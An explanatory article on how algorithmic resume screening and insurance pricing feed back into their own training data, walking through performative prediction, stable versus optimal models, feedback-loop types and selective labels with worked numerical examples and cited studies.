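# Automated resume screening and insurance pricing: how scoring people changes the data behind later decisions

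## How do employers and insurers turn records about people into decisions?

Automated resume screening uses software to sort job applications before a recruiter reads them. Insurance pricing sets what each customer will pay for cover, based on what the insurer knows about that customer and about others with similar records. Insurers were dividing customers into price classes long before they had computers, but software that predicts who will suit a job is more recent. Both practices now often rely on a score, which is a number that a model gives a person. Employers use the score to shortlist or reject applicants, and insurers use it to set prices.

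Scores affect what data employers and insurers collect later. An employer finds out how someone performs in a job only after hiring them, and an insurer sees claims only from drivers who took its policy. Those records are used to train the next version of the model, which therefore learns partly from the effects of the last one. How much one version affects the next depends on details such as what exactly the model predicts and what happens to a person with a bad score.

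A model here is a formula with adjustable weights. Its inputs are called features, such as years of experience or a driver's age. The label is the recorded outcome that the model should predict, such as being hired or making a claim. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels in past records as closely as possible. Retraining repeats this on records that came in while an earlier version was in use. A proxy variable is a feature that stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for race.

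### One job application

An invented applicant ran supply depots in the army, then spent eight months caring for a sick parent, and now applies for a sales job at a large company. Her trouble starts at screening, the second of four hiring stages described in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025). Screening follows sourcing (finding candidates) and comes before selection by interview and evaluation of the people hired.

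Her application goes first into an applicant tracking system, the database in which a company stores and manages applications. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) describes how such systems typically work. The employer sets requirements, such as a degree or a licence, and the software removes everyone who lacks them. It then ranks the rest on preferences such as years of experience or certain keywords. Of the employers who used these systems to screen for mid-skill jobs, 48% filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. That filter would reject our applicant whatever the reason for her gap. She might also be rejected for not using the right keywords. Joseph Fuller told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that veterans often describe their skills in words that don't match the ones employers search for, so a firm looking for sales experience never considers them.

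A filter like this treats a candidate as good if their file matches the list of requirements. It isn't trained, and it has no label. In the same survey, 72% of employers said that for mid-skill jobs they reused the old posting or changed it only slightly, and Fuller and colleagues argue that requirements pile up over the years as a result. Of the employers surveyed, 88% agreed that the process screened out qualified high-skill candidates for not matching the exact criteria, and 94% said the same of mid-skill candidates.

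A model trained on past hires replaces the list with weights. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built one from the records of a Fortune 500 firm recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The features came from applications, and the label was whether an applicant, once interviewed, ended up being hired. Their method was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of uninformative features to zero. It adds up the weights that apply to a person into a total z and converts the total into a probability:

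p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In a made-up example, the starting value is −2.2, a previous sales job adds 0.9, a referral from an employee adds 0.6 and a long employment gap subtracts 0.4. Our applicant has only the gap, so z = −2.6 and her score is about 0.07. Someone with the sales job and the referral, and no gap, gets z = −0.7 and a score of about 0.33. If the firm interviews only applicants who score above 0.2, it will interview the second applicant but not the first.

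"Good" here means "resembles the people this firm hired after interviewing them". This differs from being good at the job, because the label reflects both the interviewers' judgement and the applicant's decision to accept an offer. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small subset of the workers hired. They recount that Amazon drew wide criticism for a screening algorithm that marked down resumes containing the word "women's". Li and colleagues also retrained their own model after each round, adding the outcomes of the applicants it had selected, but only if the firm had interviewed them. The lack of outcomes for everyone else is called the problem of selective labels.

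Other vendors don't use resumes. The company pymetrics asked applicants to play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records for about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The label is therefore roughly "already works here", and the employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples, such as its best salespeople or whoever is available.

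The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". About 1,000 of the average 2,404 applications per position (41.8%) fell below that cutoff, and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those applicants again. Some clients preferred three colour-coded bands or five tiers to a single cutoff. The company also kept each applicant's gameplay data and used it again if the person applied to another of its clients within 330 days.

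The newest systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The simplest approach is to ask the model to rank the candidates. *ConFit v3* (2026), a research system for matching resumes to jobs, includes a prompt for ranking several resumes from best to worst fit for a job description. Its instructions include a rule that the more mandatory criteria a candidate fails, the lower the match. According to court records described in HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination*, Workday, whose recruiting software many large employers use, sells a tool that extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

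*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design by engineers at the job site Indeed. A language model first splits a job description into required and preferred criteria. A smaller model then reads the criteria and a candidate's profile and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 5. The score is the average grade, weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities for grades 1 to 5 are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, the score is 0.05×1 + 0.10×2 + 0.20×3 + 0.40×4 + 0.25×5 = 3.7. In a live experiment, the system cut the rate of poor matches, judged from the employer's side, by 27.3% compared with the hand-weighted formula it replaced. The system finds candidates for recruiters to contact and does not sift applications, but a ranker for applicants could work the same way.

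Indeed had too few records of recruiters' behaviour on this service to train a ranker from scratch, so another language model wrote most of the training labels, grading how well each candidate met the employer's requirements and how well the job suited the candidate. Where Indeed had observed a real outcome, that outcome took precedence over the model's grade. The ranker's scores therefore mostly reflect how the grading model would rate a candidate, and partly how recruiters reacted to past candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, lists circularity and dependence on the grading model among the risks of this approach.

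US regulators' standard test for the results of any selection method is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all of pymetrics' applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But under US guidance the test applies to each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

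Because of the significance condition, small employers will rarely fail this test, whether or not their selection is fair. Suppose that, for one job, an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, and the standard test for comparing two proportions gives z = 2.1, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the employer instead selects 24 of 40 and 18 of 40, the ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to 1.3 and the employer passes.

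Nobody has a good count of how many employers screen applicants by algorithm. Figures from the *Hidden Workers* survey imply about 59% in 2020, and much of that will have been plain filtering with nothing learned from data. The estimate multiplies the 63% of surveyed employers that had a recruitment management system (75% in the US) by the 94% reported to screen by algorithm, which can only be a share of the employers with such a system. A widely repeated claim puts the share of all employers at over 90%; Bommasani and colleagues say it of US employers, and Li and colleagues cite *Hidden Workers* for the 94%.

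More recent survey figures differ, mainly because the surveys count different things. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organizations used AI for recruiting. The share using it for HR work of any kind was 39%, ranging from 33% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees to 60% of those with 5,000 or more. The data are unweighted, the report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and "recruiting" includes tasks like scheduling interviews. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 poll by the resume company Resume Genius, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI, but only 6% said it could advance or reject people with limited human review.

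That 6% looks low next to what the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, heard from employers. Its *Recruitment rewired* (2026) drew on conversations with more than 30 employers and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, and this was not an audit. *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (The Irish Times, November 2026) reported that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications. This can be true even if most employers have no such filter, because the large firms that have one attract a great many applicants.

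### One car insurance quote

Suppose a 33-year-old driver asks for six months of liability cover, the part of a car policy that pays for harm to other people. The insurer starts with what he will probably cost. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) describes a premium, in its crudest form, as the expected cost of accidents across a group, which is how often claims happen times how much each one costs. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses records from a large US car insurer from 2012 to 2016. The insurer's average customer made 0.05 liability claims per six months, or one in ten years, and cost $164 in claims, which implies about $3,300 per claim. The same customer paid $380. The difference covers overheads and marketing, and the rest is the insurer's margin.

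One price for everybody would do if there were only one insurer. Suppose half of all drivers cost $100 and half cost $300, and everyone pays $200. A rival that can tell them apart offers the cheaper half a policy at $120, and the first insurer is left collecting $200 from people who cost $300. It has to start telling them apart as well. Hence rating factors, the characteristics that raise or lower a premium. Jin and Vasserman summarize the usual US formula as a base rate times a series of factors, plus a loading for overheads and markup. The numbers in this example are invented, and chosen to land on the $380 average:

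| Step | Based on | Factor | Running price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | State and date | – | $200.00 |
| Driver | Age, licence history | × 1.10 | $220.00 |
| Vehicle | Model, year | × 0.95 | $209.00 |
| Location | Population density of the postcode | × 1.20 | $250.80 |
| Tier | Past claims, traffic violations, credit record | × 1.05 | $263.34 |
| Coverage | Limit the customer chooses | × 1.15 | $302.84 |
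| Loading | Overheads, markup | + $77.16 | $380.00 |

Because the factors are multiplied together, changing one scales the whole premium before the loading is added. If our driver moves to a postcode with a location factor of 0.90, his premium drops to about $304, even though his car and record haven't changed.

Actuaries commonly get these factors from a generalized linear model, a regression that adds up effects on a logarithmic scale so that they multiply in dollars. The features are the characteristics in the table, and the label is the number or cost of claims. If drivers in crowded postcodes cost 20% more than otherwise similar drivers elsewhere, the location factor is about 1.20. The procedure doesn't require a factor to cause accidents. Barry and Charpentier recount that plaintiffs in US lawsuits of the 1980s argued that gender predicted claims only because women drove less, which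 made it a proxy for mileage. In a similar dispute over credit records, insurers said that a good credit score reflects careful habits, while critics said that it predicts whether people file a claim after an accident, not whether they have one. Insurers train their models on claims, so their data alone cannot settle this dispute.

At renewal, the insurer also uses the driver's own past claims to set the premium, which is called experience rating. At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, a recent claim brought a surcharge of 10% to 50%, which would raise our driver's premium from $380 to between $418 and $570. Customers without a claim saw almost no change in price. Switching insurers only partly avoids the surcharge, because the claim also goes into industry databases that other insurers consult. Some insurers also use telematics, a device or app that records how the customer drives.

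Surveys of how many insurers use machine learning need careful reading. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, bring together four that US state regulators ran through their national association, the NAIC:

| Line of business | Year | Insurers | Using, planning or exploring AI | Of all insurers, for rating or pricing | Counts generalized linear models as AI? |
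|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 40% | No |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 46% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | 40% | Yes |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | 63% (includes plan design) | Yes |

Both percentage columns include firms that were only planning or exploring, and the surveys mostly covered larger insurers. A bigger limitation appears in the last column, which draws on NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). A car insurer that set all its prices with a generalized linear model would not have counted as using AI for rating, even though the model learns from past claims just as a neural network would. Feedback depends little on which kind of model an insurer uses, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to how many car insurers are exposed to it.

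### A rejection and a price

When the former depot manager scores 0.07, the employer records a rejection. It can't find out later whether this was a mistake, because it will never see her sell anything. She can apply elsewhere or rewrite her resume, but this employer's record of her ends with the rejection.

The driver facing a $570 renewal has more options. He can leave, as 5% to 20% of customers did after each period at the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, and take his future claims to a competitor. If he renews, the insurer sees his next six months of claims and can check its estimate, but he may respond to the price by driving more carefully or by paying for the next dent himself and not reporting it. A high premium, unlike a rejection, still brings in data about the people who accept it, but it also affects who accepts it and what they report.

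## How can a prediction change the data it is later judged by?

When an insurer checks its predictions against next year's claims, it is using data that those predictions helped to produce. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument and a reply from the 1950s in *Performative Prediction*. In that reply, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

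That reply concerned a single forecast for a whole economy. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and machine-learning theory long assumed that these predictions would not change the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction*, their term for prediction in a setting where using the model changes the data. In their main example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

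### A premium that chases its own effects

Take an invented insurer that charges every customer the same premium, equal to the claims it expects from an average customer, with nothing added for overheads or profit. When the premium rises, the customers with few claims are the first to leave. Suppose that, as a result, the average claims of those who stay are

average claims = 400 + 0.3 × premium

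The insurer starts with a premium of $400. Each year it retrains its model by setting the new premium to the previous year's average claims.

| Year | Premium | Average claims of those who stay | Shortfall per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400.00 | $520.00 | $120.00 |
| 2 | $520.00 | $556.00 | $36.00 |
| 3 | $556.00 | $566.80 | $10.80 |
| 4 | $566.80 | $570.04 | $3.24 |
| 5 | $570.04 | $571.01 | $0.97 |

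The premium rises towards the solution of p = 400 + 0.3p, which is 400 / 0.7, or about $571. It stops there because customers who pay $571 cost $571 on average. The records support each increase, but claims rose only because of the previous increase. An actuary who saw only the third column might attribute the rise to the price of car repairs.

With a steeper response, the premium never settles. If average claims are 400 + 1.2 × premium, the insurer charges $400, then $880, $1,456 and $2,147, because each extra dollar of premium adds $1.20 to the average claims of whoever remains. In practice, the insurer would run out of customers. Claims can also fall as the premium rises, for instance if a high premium makes people drive more carefully. With average claims of 800 − 0.5 × premium, the premium goes from $400 to $600, $500, $550 and $525, and settles near $533. If the slope were below −1,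 these swings would get wider every year.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe all such cases with a distribution map. The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a model. For the insurer, θ is only the premium. For an employer with a trained screening model, θ is all the weights on sales experience, referrals, employment gaps and so on. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that will arise if the firm uses the model θ. The data include both features and labels, so D(θ) can describe changes in who applies, what their files contain and how they turn out.

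A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on one record z. The insurer's loss is the squared error, (z − θ)², where z is a customer's claims. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning θ appears only inside the loss. Here it also determines where the records come from, and the firm usually doesn't know how. Retraining avoids the difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed. If θₜ is the model now in use, the next model is

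θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, as it does at $571. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A firm can easily test for stability by collecting data under its current model, fitting again and checking whether the new model does better on those data. It can't test for optimality this way, because data collected under one model don't show what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

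A hiring model could reinforce its own predictions. Suppose it is trained to predict whether an interviewed applicant will be hired, and interviewers see its scores and favour applicants with high ones. High scorers then get hired more often. When the model is retrained on those decisions, its earlier scores match them well, so its weights stay the same. The hiring records would not show whether other applicants would have done the job better.

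### When does retraining settle?

The answer that Perdomo and colleagues prove depends on three constants.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The earth mover's distance measures this movement. If each set of data were a heap of sand, it would be the smallest average distance one could carry the grains to reshape one heap into the other. If every customer's claims rise by 30 cents for each extra dollar of premium, ε is 0.3.

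The second constant, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how sharply the error must grow as the model moves away from its best fit. With a large γ, the loss is shaped like a steep valley with a clear lowest point, while with a γ of zero the valley can have a flat floor.

The third, β, is the smoothness of the loss, which is the most its slope can change when a record or the model changes by one unit.

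By the theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε is below γ/β. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart, and a difference of that size changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the models get closer together with each round, and after k rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε at 0.3, the insurer's distance from $571 shrinks by 70% a year, as in the table.

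If one of the conditions fails, retraining may still settle, but it is not guaranteed to. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches ½. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. A hiring system with a cutoff, such as the one at pymetrics, need not produce such a jump in its data. If applicants' scores are well spread out, a slightly different model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the data as a whole change only slightly.

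Curvature is a more serious obstacle for hiring models. The loss of a logistic regression, such as Li and colleagues' model, can be almost flat in some directions. The kind of penalty they used doesn't fix this, but a penalty on the squared size of the weights would, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding one. Neural networks don't meet the original conditions. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey later results that state the conditions in terms of a model's predictions instead of its weights. Neural networks satisfy these versions much more easily.

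A second theorem limits the distance between any stable model and any optimal one to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. If people barely react to the model, ε is close to zero and the two models are nearly the same. If people react more strongly, the limit may be too large to be very useful.

### A lower error at a worse price

So far the insurer's stable premium can also be its optimal one. If the spread of claims stays the same at every premium, nothing predicts better than $571. Now let the spread grow. Suppose that half of the customers who stay cost $400 each whatever the premium, and the other half cost $400 + 0.6 × premium each, because higher prices leave a more and more accident-prone group. Average claims are still 400 + 0.3 × premium, so retraining still leads to $571. But the squared error now has two parts:

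PR(θ) = (0.7θ − 400)² + (0.3θ)²

The first part is the squared gap between the premium and average claims. The second is the variance, which measures how much customers differ. The sum is lowest when 1.16θ = 560, which gives a premium of about $483. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Premium | Cheaper half cost | Costlier half cost | Average claims | Typical error |
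|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $640 | $520 | $170 |
| $483 (optimal) | $400 | $690 | $545 | $158 |
| $571 (stable) | $400 | $743 | $571 | $171 |

At $483, the predictions are $62 too low on average, so the insurer loses that amount per customer. They still have the lowest error, because this price keeps the customers more alike. No insurer would choose the price for that reason, so "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. Retraining would start the premium climbing again, because recorded claims would average $545. The second theorem's bound can also be loose. If premiums must lie between $0 and $1,000, it guarantees only that the two prices are within $600 of each other, and in this example they are $89 apart.

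Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting performative risk in two. Let φ be the model in use and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = [loss of θ on today's data, D(φ)] + [change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ)]

A model can make the first term small by fitting the present pattern well, which is the usual meaning of "learning" in machine learning. It can also make the second term negative by moving people into a pattern that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. At the stable premium of $571, switching to $483 would raise the typical error on today's data from $171 to $193. Once customers have responded to the lower price, the error falls to $158. Ordinary retraining tries to reduce only the first term, so it wouldn't find this improvement. To find it, the insurer would have to know D(θ) or experiment with other prices.

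Steering can also make predictions more extreme. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to recruits in a sales team. Suppose there are two kinds of resume, and that without any scores 70% of recruits with the stronger kind would succeed and 30% of those with the weaker kind. Managers see the scores and give more coaching to recruits with high ones, so each percentage point by which a score is above or below 50% moves the recruit's real chance by another 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83% and 17%, while the real rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its error is still slightly lower than the stable model's because it moves the real rates further from 50%, which makes the outcomes less uncertain.

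*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyzes yes-or-no outcomes that change linearly with the prediction. When outcomes move towards the prediction, as with the coached recruits, minimizing performative risk biases the predictions towards the extremes and moves the outcomes the same way. In the long run, a forecaster who repeats the last observed rate has no such bias. When outcomes move away from the prediction, as on a road that fills up because an app called it empty, this simple forecaster shifts the outcomes more than minimizing performative risk does. The results come from formulas and simulations, not deployed systems, but they give a reason to doubt that a firm should aim for the performative optimum even if it could find it.

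How much a firm can change the data through its predictions depends on its position. A small insurer has little influence on how carefully people in a country drive, but its price can easily change which drivers it insures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, a measure of this ability that they think could help in antitrust investigations of digital platforms.

### Five places where a decision feeds back

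The distribution map shows that the data change, but not how. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) followed decisions through each step of a scoring system and found five places where they can feed back. The definitions in the table are theirs, and the cases are illustrations.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Hiring | Insurance |
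|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision next time | People from a group that an employer often rejects stop applying | Drivers who expect a high quote don't ask for one |
| Individual | What the person is really like | A rejected applicant learns the software that the job requires | A driver with a surcharge starts to drive more slowly |
| Feature | What the file says about the person | An applicant copies keywords from the job posting into her resume | A driver reports a lower mileage without driving any less |
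| Outcome | The result that becomes the label | A manager gives a low-scoring recruit the worst sales territory, and he sells little | A driver pays for a dent himself, and the insurer records no claim |
| Model | Whose results enter the training data | The employer has sales figures only for people it hired | The insurer has claims only from drivers who took its policy |

Several loops can operate at once, and one event can belong to two of them. When a driver doesn't report a dent, the missing claim affects this year's label, and it becomes a feature at the next renewal because insurers use past claims to set prices. Sampling and model loops are easy to confuse. People who never apply because of a sampling loop are missing from the data entirely, while applicants rejected in a model loop are recorded without a result.

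Anyone who retrains a model most needs to know whether a decision changed the person or only the record. A driver who slows down and a driver who doesn't report a dent both look cheaper to insure in next year's data. The insurer is right to lower its estimate for the careful driver, who will have fewer accidents. The other driver is as risky as before, and may well report the next accident if it is a big one. Claims records alone don't show which driver is which. Pagan and colleagues make the same distinction for college applicants, who can prepare for the course or just for the admission test. They add that research papers often describe a change in people's qualifications when only the measured features change. Job seekers' responses to screening software raise the same problem.

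The outcome loop doesn't fit neatly into either category. The recruit in the bad territory did sell little, so his sales record is accurate, but his ability never changed. The employer makes a mistake when it treats his sales as a measure of ability and trains the next model on them.

Different loops also call for different remedies. Pagan and colleagues link sampling and model loops to data that no longer represent the population. An employer could correct for this by collecting results from more kinds of people. They link feature and outcome loops to poor measurement, and the remedy there is to measure something else. In an individual loop, the data may accurately reflect the different positions in which earlier decisions have left people, and better records won't undo those differences. Feedback can also reduce a bias. In one simulation, Pagan and colleagues found that a feature loop gradually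 removed an online recommender's initial error in measuring one group's interests.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes two ways these loops mislead the people who run a model. If a prediction causes the outcome it predicts, retraining makes the model overestimate the risk, and its measured accuracy looks better than it should. If a prediction triggers help that prevents the outcome, retraining makes the model underestimate the risk. The paper gives the example of a hospital that follows up patients whom a model predicts will return. If the follow-up works, the retrained model will rate such patients as low risk, even though they would still be at risk without it. An employer who coaches low-scoring recruits could make the same mistake and stop the coaching because the recruits' later success made it seem unnecessary.

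### Finding out what D(θ) is

The original theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But customers who left last year don't come back the moment the price drops. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which the new data depend on both the model and the previous data. In its simplest form, only a fraction of people respond in each period. If half of the insurer's customers respond each year and average claims start at $400, the premium rises from $400 to $460, then $499, then $524. It still approaches $571, but more slowly. Other extensions cover several firms whose models act on the same population. Repeated retraining can settle in that case too, but under some conditions the models never settle and behave chaotically.

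People also rarely know the weights inside a model. They react to a quote, a rejection, or what they have heard about the system. The branch of the theory that covers outcome performativity assumes that features stay fixed and that each person's outcome depends on their own prediction but not on anyone else's. This makes the best model much easier to work out. For a yes-or-no outcome, it gives each person the prediction with the lower expected loss, which can be calculated from how likely the outcome is after each possible prediction. The coached recruits fit this description as long as there is enough coaching for everyone. If a manager has time to coach only three of them, each recruit's outcome also depends on the others' scores, and the assumption fails.

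All of this requires some knowledge of D(θ), which firms rarely have. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Such a map would cover only the models that somebody had tried, and it would be of little use once the model's design changed. Collecting it could also be very expensive or unethical. Most experiments therefore start from a real dataset, often of loan applicants, and add an invented rule for how people respond. They can show that a method works if people follow the rule, but they can't show that people follow it. The path to $571 in the insurance example likewise follows from an invented slope of 0.3, which no insurer measured.

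Fybish and Susnjak also count the unknown map among the main difficulties, and they warn that retraining may settle on a model far from the optimal one. In the worst case, the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that the stable and optimal models are close only when people's response is weak compared with the curvature of the loss. Without an estimate of ε, which measures that response, a firm can't tell whether this condition holds.

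The effect of a prediction is also hard to isolate when it develops over years. If the insurer in the example retrains annually, it needs about five years to get within a dollar of its stable premium. Repair costs, cars and competitors also change in that time, so a rise in claims from $520 to $556 could come from the insurer's price increase or from more expensive repairs. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method for telling the two apart, but it requires a firm to deliberately give some people wrong predictions. A firm could instead leave a group of people outside the model's influence and compare their outcomes, but this can also be hard to justify.

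Firms may be able to learn something from their past predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when past records can be used to infer what a person's outcome would have been under a different prediction. They proposed training a second model on each person's features and the prediction they received. This generally fails because most models are deterministic, meaning the same features always give the same prediction.

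Suppose a driver's claims are 100 × r + 0.3 × premium, where r is a risk rating, and the insurer charges a premium of 200 × r. A driver with a rating of 3 pays $600 and claims $480. The insurer's records fit the true rule for claims perfectly, but they fit two false rules equally well. One is that claims are 160 × r and premiums have no effect, and the other is that claims are 0.8 × premium and the rating has no effect. All three rules give the same claims for every customer so far, but they give different predictions for what would happen if the insurer changed its prices.

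Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the records can settle the matter:

- The predictions contain some randomness. If the insurer adds or subtracts $50 at random, drivers with the same rating pay prices $100 apart, and their claims differ by $30 on average, which reveals the 0.3.
- The model is more complicated than the real relation between features and outcomes. If the premium bends with the rating while the drivers' underlying risk follows a straight line, any matching bend in the claims must come from the premium.
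- The predictions come in steps. Drivers just above and just below the boundary between two price tiers are nearly identical, so a jump in claims at the boundary points to the effect of the price.

In simulations based on US census data on incomes, the second model recovered the effect of the predictions in all three situations, and a small amount of randomness was enough. When the original model was deterministic and simple, a second model that included that model's predictions did worse on a new set of predictions than one that ignored them. Even where the second model succeeded, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using the results for small changes to a model, because the conclusions depend more on assumptions the further the new predictions are from the old ones.

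Their method assumes that predictions change outcomes but not who is in the data, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. An insurer breaks the first assumption whenever a price drives customers away. The $30 difference between randomly priced drivers might then mean that drivers behaved differently at the higher price, or that the safer ones had left. Employers often break the second, because one applicant's high score can cause another to lose an interview. Random pricing may also be impossible. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lenders face regulatory limits on the equivalent practice of setting interest rates partly by chance. Many firms already use price tiers and score cutoffs, which they can learn from without such an experiment, but only if they kept the prediction each person received. The datasets that researchers usually work with seldom include those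 predictions.

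## What does an employer learn about the applicants it rejects?

An employer can check its scores only against the results of the people it let through, even if it keeps every score it gives. This problem, known as selective labels, also arises outside hiring. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers*, give the examples of a bank, which can't observe whether someone would have repaid a loan it refused, and a judge, who can't observe how a defendant she jailed would have behaved on bail.

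If only 5% of applicants passed the last screening, a model trained on their results may be accurate for them and badly wrong about the rest. The employer's own tests won't reveal the error because they use the same 5%. Fairness tests have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can pass a fairness test on the people an earlier process selected and still fail it on the full applicant pool.

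### Why more data from the same filter doesn't help

More data normally improves a model because random errors average out. Selective labels cause two kinds of error that don't.

Some applicants are missing from the data altogether. Suppose a firm's software rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than six months, including the former depot manager. After ten years the firm has thousands of interview results, but none for anyone with a gap that long. A model trained on those results can still score her, but only by assuming that the patterns found in other applicants also hold for her. Another ten years of interviews through the same filter would not test that assumption.

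The other comes from information that recruiters had and the database lacks. Suppose the firm does interview a few people with long gaps, but only when an employee vouches for them. They do well at interview, and because the model has no feature for the recommendation, it overrates everyone with a gap. Doubling the data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Chen and colleagues treat this as the realistic case wherever people made the earlier decisions, since we seldom know everything they took into account.

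### Ten interviews from group B

An example shows how a model can get stuck. An employer has interviewed 500 applicants from group A and hired 30% of them, and has interviewed 10 from group B and hired 20%. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share hired and n is the number of interviews. Adding 1.96 standard errors to p gives the upper end of the usual 95% range.

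| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviews | 500 | 10 |
| Hired | 150 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 12.6 points |
| Upper end of the range | 34.0% | 44.8% |

A model that ranks applicants by these estimates puts group A first. If A always has enough applicants to fill the interview slots, the employer never interviews anyone from B again, and the estimate for B stays at 20% however many times the model is retrained. Yet even if the employer would hire 35% of B's applicants, a sample of ten would produce two or fewer hires about one time in four.

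Ranking by estimates can preserve a group's estimate when it is too low, but corrects it when it is too high. If four of the first ten from B had got the job, the model would have ranked B first at 40%, the employer would have interviewed more applicants from B, and the estimate would have moved towards the true rate.

A model that ranks by the upper end of the range puts B first, at 44.8% against 34.0%. This is exploration: the employer interviews people from B partly because it knows little about them. If the true rate is 20%, the range shrinks as results come in, and after about 25 more interviews its upper end drops below group A's. The employer then goes back to A. The experiment has produced 5 hires where 25 interviews from A would have produced 7 or 8. If the true rate is 35%, the employer gains about 5 extra hires for every 100 interviews it moves from A to B, for as long as it keeps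 hiring. (With only ten interviews the 95% range is a rough approximation, but the ranking works the same way with a better one.)

### Two algorithms on one firm's records

Li and colleagues compared these two ways of ranking using records from the Fortune 500 firm they studied. The firm received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters, who never met the applicants, rejected 95% of them based on their files. The firm then hired only about one in ten of the people it interviewed, and each interview took a skilled employee away from other work.

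Both algorithms started from the same logistic regression, trained on the 2,617 applicants the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then processed the 39,947 applications from January 2018 onwards in rounds of 100, retraining after each round, and picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed.

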